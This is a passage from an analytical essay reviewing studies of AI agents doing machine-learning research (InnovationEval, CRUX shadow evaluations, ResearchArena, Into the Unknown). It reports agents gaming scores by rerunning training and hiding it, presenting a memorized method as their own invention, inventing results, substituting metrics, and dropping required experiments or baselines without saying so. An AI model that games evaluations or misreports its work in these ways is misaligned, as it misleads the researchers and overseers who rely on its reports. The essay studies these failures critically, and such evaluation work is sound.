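The agents described their techniques in detail in both write-ups, although the techniques had little effect. The agents barely acknowledged existing work, even where their reasoning showed they had based their methods on it. Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both.

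A reader could not easily find either problem in the write-up, because detail makes a technique look important and the overall score may well have gone up. Researchers usually test whether a component helps by running an ablation, in which they remove the component, train again and measure the difference. An agent that skips this step can credit its new mechanism with a gain that came from a longer run or a lucky checkpoint. The ablation also needs several runs with the component and several without it, or chance could make a useless component look helpful.

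It is harder to check whether a method is new. Even someone who knows the field may not recognize an older method if the agent has renamed it or combined it with something else. In InnovationEval, the agents' reasoning revealed the source. An evaluator with only the paper and the final code would have had to search the literature, and might still have missed it.

Borrowing is acceptable in ordinary engineering, and Sol's result would have been modest but useful if it had said that it adapted a known method and gained a little over the baseline. But InnovationEval measures whether agents can invent techniques, so an undisclosed source affects what the score means. Sol's 15% is better read as an upper limit on what it invented.

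### Models that probably knew the paper

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 after Epoch had built the task but before it finished the write-up. Both models' training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorized its details. Epoch ran them anyway to see whether exposure to the answer would help.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model. It derived its method from a partial reimplementation of SDPO, but did not mention SDPO or say that it had started from existing work. It knew the name, because it searched the starting code for "SDPO" while working. Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memorization. Without the transcript, readers could have mistaken its method for the most successful invention in the evaluation.

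Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and abandoned it after several negative experiments. It then presented another change as its main novelty, although that change contributed little to its score.

This is a rare case in which an agent is known to have dropped a good method, because SDPO had already worked for its inventors. Kirgis and colleagues also saw agents discard ambitious ideas after small tests, but nobody knows whether those ideas would have worked. Fable 5.1 may have made a programming error, used poor settings, stopped too early or run tests that were too small. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* reports that SDPO's gains grow with model size, since larger models are better at learning from feedback in their context. A quick trial on a small model could therefore come out negative even if the code were correct.

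Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, which should help more than a partial memory of it, but the agent still failed to match the original result. Owen and Bye take the runs by models that knew the paper as a sign that carrying out ideas, not only having them, remains a bottleneck.

That seems right for Fable 5 when it had the paper, although papers often leave out details that matter. The evidence from GPT-6 Astra is weaker. The task asked for a novel technique, which gives an agent that remembers SDPO a reason not to submit an exact copy. Astra may have fallen short because it couldn't reproduce the method, or because it changed a good method to make it look different.

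### Reward hacking, confusion or incoherence

Reward hacking means raising a score in a way that the person who set the task did not intend. Owen and Bye think reward hacking probably explains the reruns, but they do not rule out confusion or incoherence.

The transcripts show that both agents understood that repeating a run would make the method look better than it was, so they didn't lack the statistical knowledge. They may have misunderstood the assignment. The task called for a higher score than the baseline, and an agent could have treated it like a competition in which the best checkpoint wins. It might then have seen the reruns as permitted, if not very informative. But this doesn't explain why Sol didn't mention the reruns in its write-up.

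The omission might be a habit learned from human papers rather than a decision to hide the reruns. Human researchers rarely list every run they discarded, and Musgrave and colleagues found that most teams in metric learning had chosen their checkpoints by test accuracy.

Incoherence explains Fable 5's behavior better than Sol's. An agent trying to deceive its readers would probably not mention the reruns for some metrics and omit them for others, and an honest agent would mention them throughout. In a long project, an agent may also write its report from condensed notes that omit the reason for an experiment. The most useful evidence would be the agent's reasoning while it was writing. The case for deliberate concealment would be strong if the agent considered the reruns and decided to omit them, but poor record-keeping would be a better explanation if the reruns never came up.

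Other tests of the same models make reward hacking more plausible. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, which is more likely to have softened than exaggerated the finding. But METR tested the model on software tasks, and cheating rates depend on the prompt and the scaffold. In the image-classifier test, some of Fable 5's gaming appeared to be unknowing, so its record supports more than one explanation.

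Reward hacking is the most convincing description of the reruns. The agents knew that the extra runs would not improve their methods, but used part of their budget on them anyway. The evidence that they meant to mislead anyone is weaker, especially for Fable 5. Epoch could learn more by telling agents in advance that it will retrain each submitted method with new random seeds and score the average. Picking the best checkpoint from repeated runs would then gain nothing. An agent that was rerunning training to raise its score should stop, while one doing it out of habit might continue.

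### One target paper

All of these results come from attempts to match one paper. SDPO may have been unusually hard to match, or the training runs in this task may have been unusually noisy, which would have made reruns more tempting. Agents might behave differently on a problem where they could make steady progress, since Sol and Fable 5 reran training only when they were struggling.

The comparison with SDPO also favors the humans in one respect, because SDPO worked well enough to publish and many human projects on post-training produce nothing comparable. InnovationEval compares the agents with a published success rather than with a typical human team given 3,000 GPU-hours. Jaffe and Sherburn avoided this problem in TasteVal by giving human experts the same budget as the models. The agents in InnovationEval fell well short of one successful human project, but this doesn't show how often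 human researchers would have done better under the same conditions.

If the SDPO scores came from favorable runs or checkpoints, every agent's share would also be too low, so a fair comparison has to average the human method's scores over several runs as well.

Epoch plans to expand and repeat the evaluation. It will need new target papers, because newer models will probably have trained on the SDPO paper, as GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 apparently had. Each new target will have its own baseline, noise and difficulty, so 15% of one paper's gains may represent more progress than 30% of another's. Whether agents keep repeating runs when they get stuck would be easier to compare across targets than these percentages, if Epoch keeps reading the transcripts.

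## Six-day research projects graded by the authors of the original papers

Kirgis and colleagues let the agents choose the baseline and the main metrics, which Epoch had supplied in InnovationEval. They took the central research questions of two machine learning papers that human researchers had finished but not yet published, gave one question to each agent, and asked the human authors to grade the result. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agents could not have memorized the human papers or found them online, and the graders had already worked on the same questions.

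The study is part of CRUX, a project that tests AI on long, messy tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues for such tasks on the grounds that benchmarks favor work that can be specified precisely, so they can both overstate and understate what AI can do in practice.

### The questions and the scores

One question was whether a researcher could break a language model's persona, a recurring pattern of behavior, into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The agent had to produce a method, evidence on whether the traits were independent, and at least one test of how they affected a behavior it had not trained for.

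The other question was about prior-fitted networks (PFNs), such as TabPFN. A PFN reads a table of labeled examples and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. Its accuracy can drop unnoticed when the new rows differ from the examples, for instance because they come from another hospital. The agent had to design a detector that, without seeing the correct labels, raises an alarm when accuracy has dropped but not when the change in the data is harmless. The detector also had to use something specific to PFNs.

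Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 on an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. Besides the $3,000 of model usage, each agent could use rented GPUs. The six days included a one-day extension. The researchers fixed a bug in the scaffold and asked for a more readable draft, but the agents did all the engineering for their experiments.

The graders used the six-point scale of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the personas paper a 2 ("Reject"), and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the TabPFN paper a 1 ("Strong Reject"). Both were impressed by the literature reviews and found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. They objected mainly to what the agents had tested and what the agents had concluded from it.

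### Measuring personality by counting words

The personas agent chose five traits: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. Africa could see no principle behind the list, and the results did not hold when the agent expanded it to ten. The original five are mostly stylistic and easy to tell apart, which makes it easier to show that a model can vary them separately.

The agent measured a trait mainly by counting how many of the model's words came from a list associated with that trait. Africa called this potentially circular. If the agent trains a model on cheerful text and then counts cheerful words, the score will rise even if the model has learned only the vocabulary. The agent also used language models as judges, but only to corroborate some of the runs.

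The human paper, *Persona Cartography* (2026), uses five traits from personality psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. It also scores them with a language model, calibrated against a human-validated panel, and with multiple-choice tests. These choices are easier to defend because other researchers had already tested these traits on people, although nobody knows whether they are the best ones for describing language models.

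The agent also lacked a control that Africa wanted, a model trained on ordinary instructions. It compared its trait directions only with random ones. The human team trained a similar control, meant to leave all five traits alone, but that training made the model apologize for nonexistent mistakes almost as much as training for agreeableness did. Without such a control, a researcher could credit a trait with an effect that comes from the training procedure.

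Other choices made the agent's results look worse. The agent tested whether training a trait would lead to harmful behavior or reward hacking, but it never managed to produce harmful behavior. Africa suspected that the agent's small, partly handwritten training texts were the cause, because these effects are hard to elicit even in good conditions. The experiment therefore provided little evidence about whether traits influence harmful behavior.

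### A rival method with the same training budget

The usual alternative to changing weights is activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal signals while it runs. The research question described steering as flawed and specified a weight-based method, so the agent had some reason to expect changing weights to work better.

The agent first planned to make a more ambitious claim, that the traits it trained would carry over to behaviors it had not trained. It dropped this claim after an early test showed no effect, and repeated the negative result on several sizes of one model family and on a second family. A reviewing subagent rated the first draft 3 out of 10. The agent ran stronger experiments in response, then used three GPUs to test a rival steering method with the same training budget as its own method.

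That test overturned the paper's main claim, which was evidently that changing weights works better than steering. According to Africa, the final version "basically concedes that when capacity is matched, weight space isn't better".

The reversal makes sense given how these methods usually work. A researcher can build a simple steering vector without training anything, by averaging the model's internal signals over two contrasting sets of texts and subtracting one average from the other. Changing the weights takes many training steps and adjusts far more numbers. If the weight change performs better, the reason may be the extra training rather than where the change is made. Metric learning researchers made a similar mistake when they credited new loss functions with gains that came from a newer network.

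Africa's phrase refers to capacity, meaning how many numbers each method can adjust, while Kirgis and colleagues describe an identical training budget. Matching one doesn't necessarily match the other, since a steering method with few adjustable numbers might stop improving long before it used up its training budget. But a gap in capacity would normally favor the weight-based method, so it is unlikely to explain why that method's advantage disappeared.

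The weight-based method tied with steering on control, but it may still be useful for things that steering can't do. Africa suggested looking for a practical use, such as combining traits or monitoring a model. The human team did this by adding together the weight changes for agreeableness and conscientiousness, which made a model comply with fewer harmful requests while hardly increasing its refusals of harmless ones. They also compared one of their weight changes with a method that limits internal signals, but cautioned that they had not calibrated the two to match, so the agent's comparison was stricter in that respect.

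The agent found that its own comparison was unfair and reported the correction, but it ran the fair test only after a bad review. The correction left the paper without a positive result. The agent said it was finished, received the extra day, and spent nine hours testing a new method, which also failed. It used just over a third of its model-usage budget.

### From a few failed signals to a general claim

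The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that the detector it had been asked for could not exist.

Part of that argument was correct but trivial. In concept shift, the inputs look the same but the right answers change. The agent created this by relabeling the data, so that class 1 became class 2 and so on. A detector that sees only the inputs receives the same information with or without the change, so

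*P*(alarm | concept shift) = *P*(alarm | no shift).

No detector of this kind can do better than chance, whatever network it monitors. The human authors leave concept shift out of scope.

The agent also claimed that signals from inside a PFN are no better than methods that ignore the network's internals, even when the inputs do change. It had tried a handful of signals, including how much attention the network pays to each labeled example. Nguyen agreed, from experience, that these signals don't work, but the review called generalizing from them to all internal signals a "'proof by example' fallacy".

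The agent also proposed its own detector, which used only the network's confidence in its predictions. In tests with artificial shifts, this detector beat two published ones, D3M and Detectron, but the agent had written its own version of at least D3M instead of running the public code. Nobody showed that this version was faulty, but beating an unchecked copy is weaker evidence than beating the original. On real shifts, the detector's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.60, and the agent did not test D3M or Detectron on them. Nguyen also judged that the agent's detector closely resembled earlier methods.

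### How the human answer compares

The human authors published their own detector in November 2026. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, briefly retrain the last layers of the network toward two goals: correct answers on a small set of familiar, labeled rows, called the anchor, and disagreement with the network's own first predictions on the new batch. They minimize

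*L* = *L*anchor + *β* × *L*disagree,

where *β* sets the weight of the second goal and is normally 1. If the new batch resembles the anchor, the goals conflict and the error on the anchor stays high. If the batch is very different, they hardly interfere and the error falls. The detector repeats this on 50 familiar batches and raises an alarm when the anchor error for the new batch is below about 95% of those results.

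This shows that a useful signal does exist inside PFNs. How far it refutes the agent depends on the comparison. The paper tests two PFNs, TabPFN and TabICL, on seven harmful and seven harmless shifts, and its text mostly quotes whichever PFN did better on each dataset. Averaging the published figures gives a more mixed picture:

| Detector | Correct alarms, harmful shifts | Correct silence, harmless shifts |
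|---|---|---|
| Network's confidence alone | 95% | 45% |
| New detector on TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| New detector on TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| New detector, better PFN for each dataset | 96% | 68% |

With TabICL, the new detector matches the confidence score on harmful shifts and gives fewer false alarms. With TabPFN, it misses more harmful shifts than the confidence score does and gives almost as many false alarms. It has a large advantage only in the last row, which uses the better PFN for each dataset, a choice that requires already knowing the results. The confidence score has a single row, so its comparison with each PFN is approximate. The agent was wrong to claim that no internal signal could help, but it was reasonable to suspect that confidence would be hard to beat.

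Nguyen and colleagues also chose the detector's learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each dataset and PFN, using data they knew had shifted. They disclose this, acknowledge that their formal limit on false alarms doesn't cover it, and report that one fixed rate gave similar average detection.

### Small tests that reject good ideas

After agents made hasty decisions in pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues told them not to start writing for 48 hours unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient. The personas agent still stopped exploring after five of its planned 42 hours. It had tested one of three methods, seen some positive results and ignored the other two methods.

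Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small tests, and an invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that a new method really is two points better than the baseline, that single runs have a standard deviation of two points, and that the agent keeps an idea only if the gain is statistically significant. Even if it knows exactly how noisy the runs are, its chances of keeping the idea are:

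| Runs of each method | Chance of keeping a good idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 5 | 35% |
| 20 | 89% |

An agent that tested six equally good ideas with one run each would reject all six about half the time. It could then report six negative results without fabricating or hiding anything. Nguyen's experience suggests that the TabPFN agent was right to reject the particular signals in its paper, so this example shows a risk of the procedure but doesn't explain every rejection.

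### Why self-flattery is a poor explanation

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no significant reward hacking, by which they mean hiding or misrepresenting experiments or data to support a more compelling conclusion. The agents started with marketable claims but later dropped them. Seven of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected an agent to p-hack or report results selectively, so the finding did not simply confirm the team's expectations.

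The easily separated traits, the word counts and the rewritten rival all made a positive result for the agents' own work more likely. Africa wrote that the personas results seemed "clearly a result of post hoc choices". Such choices need not count as reward hacking under Kirgis and colleagues' definition, as long as the agent described them accurately. But weak training texts, small datasets and early rejections worked against the agents, which points to poor judgment.

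In a more ambiguous case from the logs of the TabPFN run, repeating the experiments on a second network briefly seemed to contradict the agent's negative conclusion, until the agent checked the statistics and found an error. This was good practice if the agent checked its other results just as carefully. But it may have checked only the unwelcome one, much as the agents in the immigration study by Miao and colleagues looked for problems mainly in results they doubted.

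The absence of misreporting also depended on the main agent double-checking its subagents' work, as instructed. In five cases, a subagent invented or misrepresented results, and the main agent caught all five before the final draft.

### Early retreat as a form of gaming

Some collaborators disagreed with the clean verdict and argued that settling early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking. The agents had to hand in a paper. Showing that a method is useful requires a method that works, whereas an agent can write up a negative result from whatever it has already tried. An agent that wanted to finish with the least difficulty would therefore settle for a negative result, and its honesty about the failures would make that choice look respectable.

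The agents' own reviewer never accepted the negative papers, which is evidence against the idea that agents wrote them to raise their scores. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they wrote them to finish. The TabPFN agent ended with 59% of its model budget unspent. A researcher could test whether the requirement to produce a paper led to the sweeping negative papers by letting some agents honestly report no progress instead. If those agents stopped writing such papers, the requirement was probably the cause. If they still dropped ideas after small tests, poor judgment would be more likely.

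Kirgis and colleagues prefer to call the failure a lack of creative problem solving, partly because the phrase describes what the task required and leaves open why the agents failed.

### Spotting a flaw without acting on it

The agents received plenty of criticism. A subagent that saw only the finished manuscript reviewed each draft, and the agents could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools. The subagent's final reviews overlapped heavily with the experts':

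| Project | Expert's objection | AI reviewer's version |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The traits look hand-picked | The traits are "the friendliest possible case" |
| Personas | The word count may be circular | A word list may be measuring topic instead of verbosity |
| TabPFN | The general claim is "a huge leap" | Six failed statistics cannot rule out a better one |
| TabPFN | The paper has no original positive contribution | The method is off the shelf and mostly confirms what people expected |

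The agents' system could therefore recognize these flaws, so ignorance probably does not explain them. However, the AI reviews listed the serious problems among many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. The experts considered the choice of data and the unsupported generalization reasons to reject the papers.

The agents ran additional experiments after some reviews, including the matched-budget test. But when the criticism was fundamental, they usually narrowed the claim and added caveats instead of running the missing experiment. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the subagent never recommended acceptance, and neither agent started over. Nguyen praised the honest account of limitations in the TabPFN paper but still gave it the lowest score.

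The agents also put too much weight on favorable reviews. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, although the other reviewers were much more critical, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports.

These reviews don't show that AI reviewers can judge research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts. Testing whether the subagent can tell good papers from bad ones would require giving it some good ones too. It was also too generous, mostly giving a "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright.

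### A repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra

To check whether OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 had caused the problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's scaffold, Codex. They ran the model in its "ultra" mode, which coordinates several agents. This time, whenever the agent stopped early, a program gave it a new review and sent it back to work.

The agent had the opposite problem with its budget, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money trying hypotheses. By the time it began scaling up one solution, it could no longer afford large experiments and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. It did find and use a dataset with a real shift, register its hypotheses and report a negative result. But Kirgis and colleagues again found underpowered experiments and no novel contribution.

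In InnovationEval, the same model repeated training runs to raise its score. The TabPFN project had no such score, and a reviewer kept rejecting the drafts. The model may have behaved differently because the tasks differed, but the scaffolds and instructions also differed, and each result comes from very few runs.

### Graders who knew the answer, and later tests

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already chosen a different approach. In a side comment, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", a complaint an ordinary reviewer could not have made. The human TabPFN team also had a stake in the methods the agent claimed to beat, since one member, Rahul Krishnan, co-wrote Detectron. Another member, Stephan Rabanser, belonged to the core team that ran the evaluation. These connections may have lowered the scores, but the AI reviewers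 raised many of the same objections, and anyone can check the main ones against the papers.

Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail. The human teams also had far more time and computing power, though the agents left much of theirs unused. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the essay presenting the study, acknowledges that its authors are known for a particular position in the debate about AI automating AI research, which could have influenced their work. They recruited collaborators with other views, released the logs and reviews, and want to include critics in future core teams. In a comment on the essay, a reader objected that many of the failures, such as poor budgeting, could come from the scaffold rather than the model. The repeat on Codex partly answers this objection but covers only one of the two questions.

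*Into the Unknown*, a larger test that came out in October 2026, gives an agent a published paper, a scientist's idea for a follow-up and the conditions the follow-up must meet. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, nine agents wrote 135 papers for it, and none met the full standard. Only 21 passed the check on research integrity, which covers such things as whether reported numbers match the recorded results. This suggests that the accurate reporting in the two shadow evaluations may not be typical. But a paper fails the check if it misses any one criterion, and the judge was a language model, GPT-6 Astra, so a paper could fail because of an honest mix-up or a mistake by the judge.

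Nobody seems to have published an independent repeat of the shadow evaluations. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still relied on these first results in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) and planned regular repeats with better models and scaffolds. A repeat that mixed unpublished human papers with the agents' papers and used graders who had not worked on the question would show how much of the low scores came from graders knowing who wrote each paper.

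## Agent-written papers reviewed with and without their code and logs

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents only two research questions. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 117 agent-written papers in 13 fields of computer science. The coding agents Claude Code (running Anthropic's Opus 4.6), Codex (OpenAI's GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (Moonshot's K2.5) each wrote three papers per field. The setup, ResearchArena, gave them the name of a field, short guidelines and a computer, which had a GPU for eight of the fields. The agents chose the question, datasets, baselines and metrics.

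One AI reviewer then scored each paper from the manuscript alone. Three others could also read the artifacts (the agent's code, logs and result files). Finally, two of the researchers inspected each manuscript and its artifacts.

### Scores based on the manuscript alone

The manuscript-only reviewer was the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which Jiang and Ng built and describe in *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*. It takes a PDF, looks up related work and rates the paper on seven qualities, such as originality and the soundness of the experiments. A formula fitted to 150 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, combines the ratings into one score. The reviewer has to judge soundness from the author's own description of the experiments.

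Zhang and colleagues also gave it 200 human submissions to ICLR 2025, half of them accepted. The "average submission" below weights the two halves by the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%.

| Papers | AI score, manuscript only | Human reviewers' score | AI reviewer recommended acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, accepted | 5.59 | 6.54 | 76% |
| Human, average submission | 5.42 | 5.50 | 60% |
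| Human, rejected | 5.34 | 5.02 | 52% |
| Claude Code | 5.45 | – | 41% |
| Codex | 4.93 | – | 13% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | – | 5% |

Claude Code's papers scored about the same as the average human submission. This means little, because the reviewer barely separates good papers from bad ones. Its scores for accepted and rejected papers differ by 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 for human reviewers. If the scores follow bell curves with the published spreads, a randomly chosen accepted paper would outscore a rejected one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure for human scores would be about 90%, but this comparison favors them because they helped decide which papers were accepted. On a different sample, Jiang and Ng report 75% for their reviewer and 84% for a single human score.

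Claude Code's average is also uncertain by about 0.2 points either way, a range that includes the averages of both accepted and rejected human papers. In its written reviews, however, the reviewer recommended fewer of Claude Code's papers than of the human papers that ICLR had rejected. Zhang and colleagues had to infer some of these recommendations from the tone of the review.

### What the artifacts revealed

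For the second review, all three coding agents read every paper alongside its artifacts. Average scores fell to 4.59 for Claude Code, 4.51 for Codex and 3.38 for Kimi Code. No paper reached the acceptance threshold of 8, and the best averaged 6.

Access to the artifacts may not explain the whole drop. The second review also used different models and instructions, and a scale that allowed only even numbers. Scores depended heavily on the reviewer. Across the same 117 papers, Codex gave an average score of 2.9 and Kimi Code 5.7. With Kimi Code as the only reviewer, Claude Code's papers would have averaged 6.2, higher than their average when reviewers saw only the manuscript. A cleaner test would have the same reviewer score each paper with and without the artifacts, as Luo and colleagues did with their auditor.

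The researchers' own inspection is better evidence. They looked for reported numbers that did not match the result files, and for settings or components that did not match the code. On the study's website, *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?*, they give the counts for each agent's 39 papers:

| Mismatch with the artifacts | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results only | 6 | 2 | 4 |
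| Settings only | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Both | 12 | 2 | 30 |
| At least one | 28 (72%) | 5 (13%) | 39 (100%) |

The paper's headline rates of 31%, 5% and 77% count only papers with both kinds of mismatch, so they understate the problem, most of all for Claude Code.

Reviewers don't necessarily make good use of artifacts when they have them. In one paper, Claude Code studied what happens when a compiler (a program that translates code for a machine to run) repeats or reorders its optimization steps. It wrote that it had tested 87 benchmarks, but the artifacts supported only 20, which a reader with only the manuscript could not have known. The three reviewers who had the artifacts still gave the paper an average of 5.33, the joint second-highest score in the study, although their instructions made mismatched results grounds for rejection.

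An agent can also replace the metric without telling readers. *ScientistOne* (2026), which includes an audit of 75 agent-written papers, describes one that reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a benchmark scored from 0 to 1. The agent had calculated its own metric and presented it as the benchmark's. The paper's baseline scored 1,537,927.99 on the same metric, so the new method won by 0.005%, and the manuscript was internally consistent. The official scorer crashed on the submitted code. Anyone who knew the benchmark's scale could have spotted the substitution without the code or logs, but a substitute metric that also ran from 0 to 1 would have been much harder to notice.

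Reviewers who have the code and logs also have to match each number to the right experiment. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that searching an agent's files only for the reported number accepts 87 to 95% of misattributed numbers, because those numbers appear somewhere in the files. They built a stricter program that also compares the labels around the number with the sentence in the paper. Human annotators agreed with 92% of its certifications, but it could certify only about a quarter of the numbers. Most of the rest were traceable too, so a failed check is only a reason for a person to look at the number.

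### Tests on one dataset or one model

Zhang and colleagues call a paper underpowered if its experiments are too limited for the question, which is broader than the usual statistical meaning. Typical examples are using a single small dataset where readers would expect several, one model size where they would expect a range, or one random seed for a comparison that depends on chance. The category also includes papers presented as pilot or feasibility studies with limited evidence.

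| Agent | Underpowered, fields without a GPU | Underpowered, fields with a GPU | Underpowered, all papers | Departed from its plan | Experiments planned per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13% | 33% | 26% | 18% | 10.6 |
| Codex | 40% | 42% | 41% | 21% | 5.7 |
| Kimi Code | 67% | 92% | 82% | 33% | 13.2 |

The definition has no numerical threshold, so these rates depend on what the two inspectors expected of a paper in each field. The differences between agents are probably too large for those expectations to explain.

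Running more seeds doesn't make up for testing on too few datasets. Suppose a new method has no advantage on average, but its true effect varies across datasets with a standard deviation of two points. On a single dataset, it has a 31% chance of a real advantage of more than one point. Running a hundred seeds would only measure that advantage more precisely. Averaging over five datasets would reduce the chance of an average advantage that large to 13%.

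In one of its papers, Codex tested whether CLIP, a network that matches images with text, classifies damaged photographs better when its text descriptions take the type of damage into account. Codex used one version of CLIP and CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, and got a negative result. The experiment can't show whether the idea would work with another model or with larger, more varied images.

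In one follow-up project in *Into the Unknown*, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the baseline when it fitted 80% of the data and predicted the rest. The method lost when Sol fitted it to the full dataset, and did worse on all three additional materials. Sol reported these shortfalls, but an agent that stopped after the first test would have reported a win.

The ResearchArena guidelines may have encouraged narrow tests, because they included instructions to use a fixed random seed and to cut seeds, model sizes or datasets from any plan that would exceed the time budget. The reviewers' guidelines included a check for whether the results came from several seeds, so an agent could lose marks for following its instructions. All three agents had the same guidelines, though, so the guidelines don't explain why Kimi Code's rate was three times Claude Code's.

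### Honest papers with too little evidence

Codex's papers had the fewest mismatches with their artifacts, but two in five were underpowered. Zhang and colleagues think the two findings are connected, because an agent that plans fewer than six experiments can usually finish them and so has less reason to invent or exaggerate results. It can then accurately describe the study as a pilot. Nine of Codex's 39 titles contain "pilot", "feasibility", "preliminary" or "exploratory", compared with none of Claude Code's and one of Kimi Code's.

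One of the nine, *DriftAnswer-Py*, tests whether accepted Stack Overflow answers still work after changes to the Python libraries they use. Its title calls it a "12-item executable pilot", so readers know at once that the test is small, but 12 answers are too few for a useful estimate. If six of the 12 answers failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 79%. The manuscript-only reviewer gave the paper 6.3, well above the average for accepted human papers, while the reviewers with artifacts gave it 4.67.

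Papers with modest labels didn't reliably score high. The nine papers averaged 4.6 from the manuscript-only reviewer, slightly below Codex's overall average. All three of Codex's papers on datasets and benchmarks scored at least 6.2, so the field may have mattered more than the label. But Zhang and colleagues found that both kinds of AI reviewer often treated an honest negative result as a strength in itself. If a developer trained agents to score well with such a reviewer, the agents might learn to run small studies and describe them candidly.

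Newer models also produced papers that were honest but lacked sufficient evidence. In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra passed every integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers. Only one of the 15 contained everything the task required, and none met all the scientist's conditions for success, though four met at least 90% of them. An integrity check compares the paper with what the agent did, so an accurate report of an inadequate experiment passes.

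Small tests mislead when an agent reads too much into them. In a twelve-week experiment described in *A Society of AI Scientists* (Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents that posted studies to a shared server and reviewed one another's work. Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that, of 552 abstracts reporting null results, 68% treated the lack of a statistically significant effect as proof that there was none. A null result from 12 examples is compatible with a large effect, even if the agent reported every number correctly.

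### Dropped experiments and missing baselines

Zhang and colleagues also recorded cases in which the agent departed from its own plan, such as when it planned a baseline but never ran it. Suppose an agent plans to compare a new method that would score 72 with a simple baseline that would score 68 and a strong recent one that would score 74. If the agent drops the recent baseline, it can truthfully report a four-point win instead of a two-point loss. If it drops an ablation, readers can't tell which part of the method produced the gain.

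Technical problems alone would tend to remove strong baselines, even if agents hadn't seen any results, because a strong baseline may be the hardest to install or need the most memory. The published rates don't show which experiments were missing or when the agents abandoned them, so readers can't use them to distinguish technical problems from selection based on results. The ResearchArena guidelines told agents to record each step they skipped and why. If those notes reached the paper, readers could at least give the comparison less weight.

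An agent may also fail to notice that an experiment is missing. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of a mathematical function at two settings, but its program for launching experiments included them at only one, so four planned experiments never ran. The agent then wrote a program to check whether everything had finished, but this checker used the launcher's list instead of the original plan. It reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and the agent kept trusting it in later reviews.

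*Into the Unknown* includes a manual reading of 64 project logs. In 21, the agent had replaced required work without permission, by running fewer experiments, choosing an easier comparison or narrowing the goal. In 34, it had recognized that it was not meeting a requirement, but documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing the problem. Kirgis and colleagues saw agents respond to critical reviews in much the same way.

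Misleading comparisons were a smaller part of the integrity failures in that study. Of the 114 papers that failed, 90 didn't match their code, 85 contained numbers that contradicted the records and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Only 21 drew misleading comparisons or conclusions, and 15 misreported baseline results. None of the 45 papers by the three agents with the best integrity scores (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5) had either of these last two problems, although in five of them the agent used held-out data during development. These counts come from a single AI judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different model regrade 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many of them as the first judge had.

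A baseline can also be missing because the agent never planned to run it. All three ResearchArena agents tended to compare their methods with older ones, even when they had discussed newer ones in the same paper and the guidelines had asked for at least one strong or recent baseline. In one case, Claude Code's study of how data-cleaning steps affect one another closely resembled an existing study, ShapleyPipe, which it neither cited nor tested against. The reviewers with artifacts gave this paper 5.33 as well. Artifacts only record what an agent ran, so a reviewer still has to know the field, or search it well, to notice a missing baseline.

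### Whether more computing power helped

Zhang and colleagues reran Codex in the eight GPU fields on newer processors with 80 gigabytes of memory instead of 48. The average score from reviewers who had the artifacts fell from 4.50 to 4.26, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They conclude that the main constraint is the agents' experimental design.

That is plausible for Codex, which planned so few experiments that it may have gained little from a faster machine. But they didn't test the other two agents, whose papers were underpowered much more often in the GPU fields than elsewhere. They also don't report whether Codex used more datasets or models on the new hardware. Review scores are a poor substitute for those counts, because a broader study could still lose marks for a dull idea.

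*Into the Unknown* provides better evidence that agents cut their experiments short for other reasons. It set no time limit, supplied eight high-end graphics processors for each of the six most demanding problems, and restarted agents up to five times if they judged their work incomplete. GPT-6 Astra still typically finished in 1.3 hours, and most of the agents stopped by choice. Longer runs by the same agent were no more likely to score well, though harder problems probably take longer, which could hide some benefit from extra time.

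### Agents that build their own tests

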